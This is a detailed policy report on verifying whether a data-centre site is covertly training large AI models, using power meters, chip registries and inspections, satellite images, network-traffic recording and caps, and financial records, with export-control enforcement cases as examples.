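Operators have a legitimate reason to remove the cycle, because a repeated swing can match the natural frequency of a generator's shaft or a long transmission line and build up until it damages equipment. In Texas, ERCOT has proposed barring large loads from repeatedly changing by more than 10 MW within five seconds. American Transmission Company, which runs power lines in the Midwest, has proposed a limit of 25 MW. The 50 MW site would be right at the Texas limit, and most larger training sites would have to smooth their load.

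One way to smooth the power draw is to give the chips extra work during the pauses. The engineers at the 150 MW cluster did this with a small program and found that it removed the swings from training and slowed the job by less than 3%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a similar program that the company uses on real training jobs. Nvidia's GB200 can also keep each chip's power above a set minimum. When Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of the chip's rated power, energy use rose by 10.5%. Oracle says the smoothing features built into some Nvidia racks last only one to two years, depending on use.

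Batteries and capacitors waste less energy, because they charge during the pauses and discharge while the chips compute. Ordinary backup batteries are not designed for this, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), so operators need dedicated equipment. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes a power supply for each rack that spreads sudden changes over 30 seconds or more. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues built a prototype that works with any training job, described in *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026). It handles 10 kW, and its parts cost $3,500. At that price, the parts for 50 MW would cost $17.5 million, about 2% of the cost of the site's H100s.

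Partial smoothing might leave enough of the cycle to detect. In the simulation, removing half of the swing near the cadence reduced detection by at most two percentage points. Removing 90% or more at around 1 Hz cut detection to 45–63% of windows. Kimpson and colleagues didn't simulate complete smoothing, but they accept it would hide training from a meter at the site's main supply.

If the smoothing comes from batteries outside the racks, the verifier can put a second meter between them and the chips. A meter on the batteries would also work, since they have to charge and discharge at the training cadence. If the batteries are inside the racks, each rack would need its own meter, which means 315 meters if the 50 MW site used GB200s. If the chips hold their own power steady, moving the meter doesn't help. A flat load is then consistent with both training and inference, and the verifier would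 have to ask how the operator has set up the smoothing and why an inference service would need it.

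## Counting and inspecting the chips

Power smoothing can hide what a site's chips are doing, but not which chips are installed. An operator can give the verifier a list of the hardware, with the quantity of each model. For some declared uses, this list is nearly enough to rule out AI training, because the machines can't train a large model. For other uses, an honest site and a dishonest one would have the same chips.

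### Hardware to expect for each declared use

| Declared use | Hardware that would draw 50 MW | What an accurate list settles |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine | 14,000 ASIC miners | These machines can't train |
| GPU mine | 200,000 consumer cards with 8 GB each | A large run would be very slow |
| Rendering farm | 69,000 server processors with 96 cores each | Training would be slow, and any accelerators need explaining |
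| Scientific supercomputer | 35,700 H100s, or about 50,000 processors like LineShine's | The machine could train, but 64-bit speed tests the claim |
| Rental cloud or inference service | 35,700 H100s or 22,700 GB200s | Only an upper limit on training |

(The figure for consumer cards assumes 250 watts each, including fans and a share of the computer.)

Consumer cards can do the arithmetic for training, but they lack fast links. Suppose many chips train a model with 14 billion weights, each on different data. At two bytes per weight, the corrections they exchange after every step come to 28 GB, and each chip usually sends about twice that, or 56 GB. An H100 can send this to other chips in its server in about 0.12 seconds, at 450 GB a second. A graphics card in a full-speed slot sends 64 GB a second and needs 0.9 seconds. Over the links many miners used, which carry about 1 GB a second, the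 exchange would take nearly a minute per step.

Developers can reduce this penalty by exchanging results less often, so a large training run is unlikely at a site that lists only consumer cards, but still possible. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart warn that pooled gaming cards could become a serious problem for verifiers, but expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice anyone assembling enough of them.

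Scientific computing allows a different test. Many physics simulations need 64-bit ("double-precision") arithmetic because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Training doesn't need it, and some chipmakers have cut back their 64-bit circuits to make room for the low-precision ones that AI customers want. The manufacturers publish these peak speeds, in trillions of operations per second:

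| Chip | 64-bit | 16-bit | 16-bit speed ÷ 64-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI300A (El Capitan) | 123 | 981 | 8 |
| Nvidia H100 | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| AMD MI355X (Lux) | 79 | 2,500 | 32 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 40 | 2,500 | 63 |
| Nvidia RTX A6000 (graphics card) | 0.6 | 155 | 260 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1.25 | 2,250 | 1,800 |

Fifty megawatts would run roughly 20,000 B300s, with a combined 64-bit peak of 2.5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. El Capitan's published 64-bit peak is more than 100 times as high, and it draws less power. An operator who declared a physics laboratory but bought B300s would therefore need a good explanation. The laboratory's simulations might run well in 32-bit arithmetic, as many weather models do, or its software might assemble 64-bit results from several low-precision multiplications. The laboratory may also have bought the chips for AI research and declared it. Finding chips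 with high 64-bit performance wouldn't rule out training, because the MI300A and the H100 are good at both physics and training.

The list of chips is least useful when the declared use is an inference service, because developers train and serve models on the same H100s and GB200s. It does give an upper limit on how much training the site could do in a given time. A thousand H100s running at their full 16-bit peak, which no real job achieves, would need nearly four months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and Thiergart would like the industry to develop chips that can only run inference, which would make it about as easy to rule out training at such a site as at a bitcoin mine.

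### Checking the list

Because the operator writes the list, the verifier needs something to compare it with. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry in which every operator records the AI chips it owns and where they are, and updates the entry when it sells one. New chips could be registered at the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make them. Existing chips are harder to register because there are millions of them and nobody has tracked them centrally.

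Sales records cover part of the gap. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The chip designer's own records may therefore end several sales before the chip reaches the building the verifier wants to check.

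On site, an inspector can compare serial numbers with those records. A serial number on a sticker is weak evidence, but the H100 and some other chips also hold a secret key. An inspector could switch on a server and have each chip prove its identity by signing a message with its key. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips protect the key well enough against a capable state, and anyone who extracted it could make another machine appear to be the registered chip.

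The key also makes remote location checks possible. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 200 km away. An operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore rates this method as harder to fool than GPS, though less precise. The method can show that a chip is in the right region, but not which hall it is in.

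Feldgoise and two colleagues compared these timed replies with in-person, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and other ways of locating a chip. Only timed replies and in-person inspections met their requirements that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. Feldgoise told Tavenner that timed replies still have "serious limitations" and that inspections would be useful for following up.

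Knowing a chip's correct location also doesn't show what it is being used for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running an American company's regional cloud or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

### How many racks to inspect

An inspector doesn't have to open every rack. If a site has N racks, k of them don't match the list, and the inspector opens n at random, then the chance of finding at least one wrong rack is

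**P = 1 − C(N − k, n) ÷ C(N, n)**

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that all n racks come from the N − k correct ones.

Suppose a site declares 315 racks of GB200s, enough to draw 50 MW, and the verifier worries that the operator has moved some of the chips to an undeclared site. Eighteen racks hold 1,296 accelerators, which could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 89 days, so it is sensible to check whether 18 racks are missing. Three racks would take about a year and a half to do the same computation.

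| Racks opened | Chance of finding one if 18 are wrong | Chance if 3 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 9% |
| 30 | 84% | 26% |
| 47 | 95% | 39% |
| 70 | 99% | 53% |

A small team could open 47 racks in perhaps a few days, and doing so gives a 95% chance of catching a diversion large enough to matter within a quarter. Catching a small diversion takes far more effort.

The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every wrong rack they open. If they noticed only half of them, the 95% would fall to about 76%. It also assumes that the operator can't correct the racks beforehand, so inspectors have to choose which racks to open on arrival and prevent anyone from moving equipment during the visit. Seals and cameras can help between visits, and Scher and Thiergart cite nuclear treaties as a precedent for this kind of shared monitoring.

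A sample drawn from the operator's list can't include a rack the operator left off. To look for extra chips, the verifier should sample from a floor plan of the whole building, including supposedly empty rooms, and check the plan against the building itself.

### Export checks in 2025 and 2026

Recent attempts to enforce American export controls show how much chip records can differ from the hardware actually in place. Since 2022 the United States has barred the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 of them there in 2024 and 2025. If those were all H100s, they would fill a dozen 50 MW sites. The estimate is very uncertain because it has to allow for undetected smuggling.

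The best-documented case concerns servers from the American manufacturer Super Micro. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and false documents named it as the final user. At a guessed price of $300,000 per eight-GPU server, that would be around 67,000 GPUs. Prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted servers to China and that thousands of non-working replicas stood in their place when the manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025. The defendants allegedly set out some of the same replicas later for a Commerce Department inspection.

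One defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and a third man has not appeared in court. Prosecutors haven't charged the company, which says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme. In a related investigation, Taiwan indicted nine people in August over allegedly forged export papers, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026).

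Whatever the court decides about Liaw, the case is a warning against accepting a matching label as proof of a working machine. An inspector should count only servers that switch on, identify themselves with a valid key, and finish a test calculation at the expected speed. In the 1990s, American officials could at least confirm that an exported supercomputer was where the exporter had said it was.

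Inspections have also failed to settle questions about Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. It reportedly made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). American investigators began looking into the company in 2024 and made an on-site check with local police in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Nvidia asked for sales records and put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list the same year, and that Singapore's police found no offence, though investigations continue.

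Megaspeed says it cooperated with the inspectors. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Megaspeed still needed a census 17 months after an official inspection, so the inspectors probably didn't give it a complete count. Staffing may be part of the reason. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these controls, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes its resources as "extremely constrained".

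### American rules on chip location

In November 2026 the United States restricted where advanced chips could go and who could use them, but did not require exported chips to report their location. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments. These devices help the authorities follow a shipment but don't give them a register of installed chips.

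A new rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from getting around the export controls by remotely using chips in third-country data centres (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

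"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. These would draw just over 1 MW and take a little more than a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Data centres that share work over a network count together, so splitting a customer's computing between linked buildings doesn't avoid the threshold.

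The most useful part of the rule for a verifier may be its requirement that data centres perform "robust due diligence on their customers" (quoted by Johnson). A rental cloud that complies should know who ultimately owns its large customers and how much computing each one gets. The licence requirement depends on those two facts, not on whether the customer is training a model.

Congress has been considering a more direct measure, the Chip Security Act. As introduced in May 2025, it would have required exporters to equip advanced chips with security mechanisms, such as regular location checks, and to report evidence of diversion (CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). A House committee passed a revised version in March 2026 that gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), Rehman, who has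 no legal training, points out that the department could choose on-site audits, timed replies or another mechanism, and that the text calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones. The sampling calculation supports the objection to periodic audits, because its 95% figure applies only if the operator can't prepare for the visit.

In mid-November the bill was one of three chip-security proposals competing for a place in the annual defence bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called its requirements "potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia did not confirm this, though since December 2025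 it has offered Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres.

### Evidence from satellite images

A verifier can count some of a site's equipment without going inside. The Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes what is visible when each pixel covers 50 cm or less. Backup generators look like rows of narrow rectangles beside the main hall. Cooling towers stand in blocks, with round fans several feet across. The smaller fans on air-cooled chillers are generally clear only in images sharper than 30 cm per pixel. Transformers mark a substation, although in hot countries the substation may be indoors. A huge building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

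Backup generators and cooling equipment give a rough idea of a site's size. Diesel generators at large sites commonly supply 2 to 3 MW each, so 50 MW of fully backed-up computing needs about 17 to 25 of them, plus spares. A site with that much grid power but no generators and little cooling equipment looks more like a cryptocurrency mine, and new cooling equipment at a former mine is a sign of conversion. Observers can't distinguish inference from training from outside the building, since both need the same equipment.

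A series of images can also give an earliest plausible date for the load, because a hall needs a closed roof and installed cooling before many chips can run there. If an operator declares that a hall is still under construction but images show that its cooling plant has been complete for months, the verifier can ask to see inside.

FAS tried this on two sites. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, where the developer Khazna announced the region's largest data centre in October 2024, FAS followed construction over time. In Memphis, Tennessee, it used images of Colossus, the AI company xAI's site, to identify equipment. The images did not match company announcements at either site, and FAS concludes that nobody should rely on official timelines, permits and company publications alone. In spring 2025, aerial photographs of the Memphis site showed 35 gas turbines, although xAI had applied for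 a permit to run 15.

Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub does similar work across the largest American sites, combining satellite images with permits and other public documents to calculate how much energy each site can use. The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. FAS accepts that satellites can't see GPUs indoors, but argues that images can be used to check construction and broadly estimate capacity. It studied sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Smaller ones may be in buildings that don't stand out.

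### Tracking chips or searching for sites

That size limit is central to a disagreement over where verifiers should put their effort. Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips from the factory onwards. They argue that a state could hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s, which needs only about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes. At 40% of peak speed, such a cluster would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 58 days. Twenty such clusters working together would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 38 days, even if the distance between them made training take 30% longer. The computation chips perform per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, so in three years a cluster of the same speed might need only 1.5 MW.

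They give two further reasons for focusing on chips rather than sites. Most data centres don't house AI chips, and some run classified government networks, so a search for sites would send inspectors to many sensitive buildings that have nothing to do with AI. The chip supply chain is also narrow enough to monitor, whereas almost any country can put up a building with a grid connection.

One reason to search for computing sites is that tracking has already missed some chips. A registry started now would omit smuggled chips unless their owners declared them. American sales records also wouldn't cover chips that China designs and makes itself. A registry of GPUs would leave out machines like LineShine, which could train AI without GPUs. Most importantly, satellites can search without anyone's permission, but a registry needs the cooperation of the states that own the chips.

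Neither side wants to rely on one method. Scher and Thiergart would use both, and think searching could work for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. Baker and colleagues list satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence. When a utility already meters a large load, the verifier has found the site and can learn more from its chips. The verifier can then check the registry and the images against each other. If the registry lists 315 GB200 racks at a site with enough cooling for 100 MW, either half the cooling plant is spare or the registry is missing many chips.

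## Network traffic inside and outside the site

A verifier can also look at the data moving between accelerators to judge whether they are working together, which a list of chips doesn't show. Tens of thousands of accelerators can train one model only if they keep exchanging results. A large site has an interconnect that joins the accelerators to one another and a slower network that links the servers to storage and the outside world. Training depends heavily on the interconnect and needs little data from outside the site.

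### Traffic between the chips

*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of weights by the bytes per value to estimate the size of the corrections that chips exchange. At two bytes per value, the corrections for Meta's 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model come to 810 GB.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart used this model to compare training with inference. Meta trained it mostly in groups of 128 H100s, each working on different data, and a step took about 6.2 seconds. At every step, each group has to send its corrections and receive the combined result:

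810 GB ÷ 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB per second, or about 1 GB per second for each chip, in each direction.

During inference, each group of chips answers its own requests, so the groups don't need to exchange data. Only tokens enter and leave each group. Scher and Thiergart allowed 17 bits per token, enough to number every entry in the model's vocabulary, and used Meta's figure of 5,000 input tokens per second on 16 chips. At that rate, a group of 128 chips would need 85 KB per second, while training needs about 1.5 million times as much.

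The difference in traffic between training and answering questions disappears within a group of chips that share a model. Each token travels between the chips as a list of 16,384 numbers, which takes 33 KB. Chips that divide up the work within each layer exchange such a list at least once for each of the model's 126 layers. At 5,000 tokens per second, each chip exchanges at least 20 GB per second just to answer questions.

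| Use | Average traffic beyond a small group |
|---|---|
| Large training run | 1 GB/s per chip |
| Simulation | 60 MB/s to 1 GB/s per chip |
| Rendering | 3 MB/s per server |
| Text inference | 660 bytes/s per chip |
| Bitcoin mining | 100 bytes/s per machine |

The figures for simulation, rendering and mining are rough estimates. Suppose a chip simulates a cube with 500 cells on each side, stores five 8-byte quantities per cell, and completes a step every second. Sending the outermost layer of cells on all six faces takes 60 MB. A program that uses Fourier transforms may have to send nearly the whole cube, which is about 1 GB for each quantity, so some simulations would look just like training. A render server that loads 50 GB of scene files for a five-hour frame averages 3 MB per second, nearly all of it from storage. The mining figure is based on a 200-byte message every two seconds.

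Averages can also hide the pattern. Links between servers carry 25 to 200 GB per second, according to *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues, 2026). A chip in the Llama run could therefore send its 6.3 GB share in a quarter of a second and leave the link quiet for the rest of the step. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, notes that readings taken once a minute smooth out such bursts. The cluster's switches also counted all traffic together, so the researchers couldn't assign it to individual jobs. A smaller job running at the same time inflated the readings for one of the jobs they studied.

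The speed of the installed network is weaker evidence of AI training than the traffic on it. Bonato and colleagues used recordings of real jobs to model how slower networks would affect them. Some jobs would have taken about the same time across a wide range of network speeds, while those using the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama depended much more on bandwidth. A slow network therefore makes a large training run less likely but doesn't rule it out.

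### Which signals separate training from inference

Scher and Thiergart assume that the operator is a state willing to spend heavily to avoid detection. That makes them sceptical of most traffic signals:

| Signal | Their judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Data rate between groups of chips | Promising, especially with an enforced limit | Training has to share corrections and inference doesn't |
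| Direction of data between chips | Unclear | Only training sends corrections back through the layers, but enforcing one-way flow probably needs custom equipment |
| Data rate inside a server | Probably not useful | Both uses need fast links there |
| Many chips changing activity at once | Weak | An operator could avoid this at little cost |
| Number of chips in a job | Weak | One party may control every job |

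Job size is a useful clue at a rental cloud, where the provider can pick out the few customers with enough chips for a large run. This works because the customers are separate companies and the provider has no reason to protect them. If one government or company controls the whole site, it decides what counts as a job, so it could record a large training run as many modest ones. The names attached to those jobs could not be relied on. The verifier would have to add up the computation across all the jobs, or measure whether their chips were exchanging data.

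### Traffic to and from the outside world

The traffic of an inference service should be easy to predict, because it sells text. In April, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a plan for recording this traffic, by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They assume that a GPU of the H100's generation produces 2,000 tokens per second, close to a speed that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported. Chatbots usually send each token as soon as it is ready, wrapped in about 200 bytes of labels. For the 35,700 H100s at the 50 MW site, this gives

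35,700 × 2,000 × 200 bytes ≈ 14 GB per second.

That traffic would fill a 100-gigabit fibre link and part of a second one, but almost all of it is data wrapped around the text of the answers. A token of English text is about four characters, so the text comes to only 0.29 GB per second. A service that sends each answer in one piece needs little more than that.

The training run from the earlier example used 42 trillion tokens, or about 168 TB of text. If the text arrived evenly over the 81 days that the H100s would need to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the incoming traffic would average 24 MB per second. The operator could also download all the text beforehand in under four hours on a 100-gigabit-per-second link. Sending out the finished model, with 400 billion weights at two bytes each, would take about a minute over the same link.

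| 50 MW site | Main external traffic |
|---|---|
| Inference at full load, one token per message | 14 GB/s out |
| Inference at full load, whole answers | 290 MB/s out |
| Inference at a tenth of full load, whole answers | 29 MB/s out |
| Training on text | 24 MB/s in |
| Bitcoin mine | 1.4 MB/s |

Low external traffic does not prove that a site is training AI. A correctly declared but lightly used inference service could send out about as much data as a training site takes in, and a service used by other computers in the same building might send almost nothing outside.

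The direction of the traffic also doesn't reliably distinguish training from serving users. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a service sends out at least roughly as much as it receives, which is reasonable for a chatbot. But the coding agents that SemiAnalysis recorded typically read about 200 tokens for each one they wrote, so a site serving agents could receive far more than it sends, as a training site does.

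Traffic is more useful for checking a detailed declaration. If an operator claims to stream tokens one at a time at full load, the site should be sending gigabytes per second, so a reading of 29 MB would contradict the claim. A reading that matched the claim would still not show that the declared model had written the text.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues propose a way to check where the text came from without showing it to the verifier. It relies on hashes. Finding different data with the same hash is practically impossible, so an operator whose traffic produced a given hash can't substitute other data later. The procedure has six steps:

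1. The operator routes every cable between the cluster and the outside world through a gateway device, at a point where the traffic is no longer encrypted.
2. The device overwrites the parts of each packet that could carry a hidden message and releases the packets on a fixed schedule. The operator and the verifier jointly generate the random numbers it uses, so neither controls them.
3. The device hashes the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hashes to the verifier. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of this signal, to check that nothing else is leaving.
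4. The operator stores the traffic and keeps an index of which prompts and answers belong to each hash.
5. Later, the verifier picks hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which hashes them again.
6. The facility runs the prompts through the declared model and compares the results with the recorded answers.

Suppose each packet carries one token, each hash covers 150 packets, and the site sends two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the operator must supply both prompts and both answers, and the facility must reproduce those 150 packets exactly.

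Each hash should cover enough text that the verifier can't recover it by guessing. If a hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash every entry in the model's vocabulary and find the match. The researchers calculate that a machine making 200 trillion attempts a second, as fast as an Antminer S21, could guess any meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens per message or having each hash cover many packets.

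Storing the outgoing traffic is affordable. For 100,000 GPUs, the researchers estimate that a year of it would fill 1,260 petabytes and that the hard drives would cost about €22.5 million. Scaled to the 50 MW site, that would be 450 petabytes and €8 million, about 1% of the price of its H100s. The researchers mean this as an upper limit, because the operator could compress the data or leave out the packaging. But they treat prompts as negligible, which would be wrong for a site serving agents.

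The secure facility can be small because it checks only a sample. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, gives the chance of finding at least one false record as

**P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

where p is the share of records that are false and n is the number checked. If 1% are false, 300 checks find one 95% of the time. If 0.1% are false, it takes 3,000. The size of the site doesn't matter.

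Passing these checks shows that the recorded work was real, but not that it accounts for the whole load. The verifier would still have to add up the computation behind the recorded answers and compare it with what the chips could have done. (Re-execution also supplies the energy measurements that narrowed the limit on hidden work.)

A record of traffic through the site's gateway makes it harder to benefit from secret training. If the operator sends the finished model out, 800 GB of data pass through the gateway, and the operator has to explain the transfer. If the operator keeps the model at the site and sells its answers, the declared model won't reproduce those answers.

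Hidden data can still get out, because the same model can give slightly different results when it runs again. Chips round numbers differently depending on the order of the arithmetic, and a verifier who tolerates these differences leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token. At the 50 MW site's full output, that is 7 megabits per second, enough to transfer an 800 GB model in about ten days. Cankaya and colleagues call this the largest remaining leak by far. Reproducing the results exactly would close it, but the operator would have to record details such as software versions and how many requests the chips processed together.

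### What engineers have built

Most of the parts needed already exist. Stock exchanges tap and timestamp their network traffic, and Cankaya cites a Frankfurt exchange that uses 60 devices to do this. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable network switch to build a device that removes hidden signals from packets at high speed. Cankaya's proof of concept for exact re-execution reproduces the rounding of one small language model.

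Nobody has built the complete gateway. Cankaya and colleagues have a software simulation that handles about 39 megabits per second, but the 50 MW service would need nearly 3,000 times that to stream tokens one at a time at full load. They expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. Security specialists would then have to try to defeat it. The design also assumes that no other connection leaves the building, and guards and sensors would have to ensure this.

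The secure facility is at an earlier stage. Cankaya suggests placing it inside the operator's site so that customers' data never leave. It would contain at least three independently built computers, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each would re-run the sampled work, and a result would leave the facility only if all of them agreed. A mismatch could come from cheating, a fault or an incorrect record, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate.

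Cryptography might eventually remove the need for this room. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can prove that a certain model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass through a 13-billion-weight model with 2,048 tokens. Running that pass without the proof would take under half a second on an A100 at 40% of its peak speed. The proof time might be acceptable for a small sample of requests, but it is far too long for every request.

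### Capping the links between groups of chips

A verifier could limit network traffic, rather than record it, so that large training runs become impractical. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a site into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors and cameras would monitor the cables and switches, and nobody would need to see the operator's code.

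The limit has to account for improvements in training over slow links. Researchers have trained small models on groups of chips that exchanged results only once every hundred or more steps, and others have compressed the exchanged data about a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart assume that both savings would work together on a large model, which would reduce the traffic needed for training from 131 GB per second to 13.1 MB per second. They suggest a cap of 125 KB per second (1 megabit per second) in each direction. This is above the 85 KB per second they calculated for inference and would make training about 100 times slower.

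Developers can also place different layers of a model in different groups, which then exchange intermediate results instead of corrections. With a model designed for this, the cap would limit training to about 12 tokens per second. Even a hundredfold improvement would leave training about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run.

The cap already looks too low for inference. At the 2,000 tokens per second that Cankaya and colleagues assume for each GPU, a group of 128 would need 544 KB per second at 17 bits per token, more than four times the cap. A cap that high would make training only about 24 times slower. The operator would also have to add each token's 200 bytes of packaging outside the group, because sending it across the link would take 51 MB per second.

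Some legitimate work needs much more bandwidth. Loading Llama 3.1 at 1 megabit per second would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would let the operator switch to a fast link occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. That suits a service that rarely changes its model, but in reinforcement learning the chips that generate attempts need updated weights much more often. Sending each group of chips a full set of weights every hour would take 225 MB per second, 17 times what the slow-link training run would need.

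Video causes a similar problem. An AI agent that watches a computer screen through a compressed video stream of 1 megabit per second uses a group's entire allowance. About a hundred such streams would need as much bandwidth as the training run that the cap is meant to prevent. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping many groups for text only and supervising the others more closely.

A generous limit on traffic entering a group and a strict limit on traffic leaving it would help, because video input and new weights only have to enter, while ordinary training also has to send corrections out. These limits wouldn't stop reinforcement learning, since the model's attempts leave the group as text, which needs little bandwidth. If most of the computation in making a model goes into generating text, a cap on links restricts only the smaller part of that computation.

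The 1-megabit cap would barely affect a GPU mine, since 128 chips would need only about 13 KB per second even if each sent its own messages. A rendering farm would need storage inside each group, because 128 servers loading scenes from outside it would take 360 MB per second. At a scientific laboratory, the cap would block any simulation that spans several groups, so a verifier would have to rely on the job log and re-execution instead.

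## Staff, contracts and accounts

Power readings, chip counts and network taps might show that 5,000 accelerators are training a model, but they can't show who ordered the work or who will keep the result. Contracts, bank records and staff may reveal both, and a verifier can start consulting them without waiting for new hardware. But operators can forge records and coach staff, so the most useful records are those that somebody outside the company also holds.

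### Records to expect for each declared use

| Declared use | Records an honest site should have | Who else holds a copy | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine | Pool payouts, power contract, credits for switching off | Pool, utility | Whether every hall was mining |
| Scientific laboratory | Awards of computing time, user agreements, requests for technical help | Users, funding agencies | What the laboratory ran on its own share |
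| Rendering farm | Studio contracts, delivery dates, software licences | Studios, software companies | Whether a studio also ordered AI work |
| Rental cloud | Leases, invoices in chip-hours, identity checks | Tenants, banks | What the tenants ran |
| Inference service | Payments from many customers, uptime guarantees, refunds for outages | Customers, payment companies | How many chips the service needed |

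Routine records are often the hardest to fake. A laboratory with hundreds of users regularly gets emails from people whose computing jobs have crashed, and those people have copies. An inference service that promises 99.9% availability can be down for only about 43 minutes a month, so it should have records of outages, complaints and a few refunds. A service that has received no complaints in six months may not have many users.

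A site's accounts should also roughly match its declared use. If the 50 MW site is a declared inference service, its accounts should show customers or investors covering the rent on its GB200s, about $147 million every 90 days. Baker and colleagues suggest financial audits like this and simple plausibility checks, such as being suspicious of a big AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations. They treat both as supplements to stronger evidence because an operator can forge documents, although forgery is riskier when employees have a safe way to report it.

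### One tenant for most of a site

If one customer rents 40 of the site's 50 MW for six months, the verifier should ask what the customer is doing, because 40 MW can power about 28,600 H100s, which could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in ten days. But a single large tenant is normal in this business. CoreWeave fills whole halls at Core Scientific's former mines, and lenders are more willing to finance a new hall if a solvent tenant has already signed a multi-year lease.

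The lease may help show whether a tenant trains models or serves the public. A tenant that serves the public usually cares about response times and backup power, and may want its capacity spread over several cities. A tenant that trains models wants thousands of accelerators on one interconnect and can tolerate occasional interruptions. Neither pattern is reliable, because very large models also need a fast interconnect for inference, and many leases let tenants run whatever they like. The verifier should also ask whether the tenant may sublet, who holds the administrator accounts, and whose engineers are called when a server fails.

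### Official warning signs

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists 11 "red flags" in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) to help chip sellers notice buyers who might pass the chips on to China. The red flags include a buyer with almost no presence online, a supposed end user whose address is a law office or a shipping company, and a cloud provider that can't confirm that its users are headquartered outside China.

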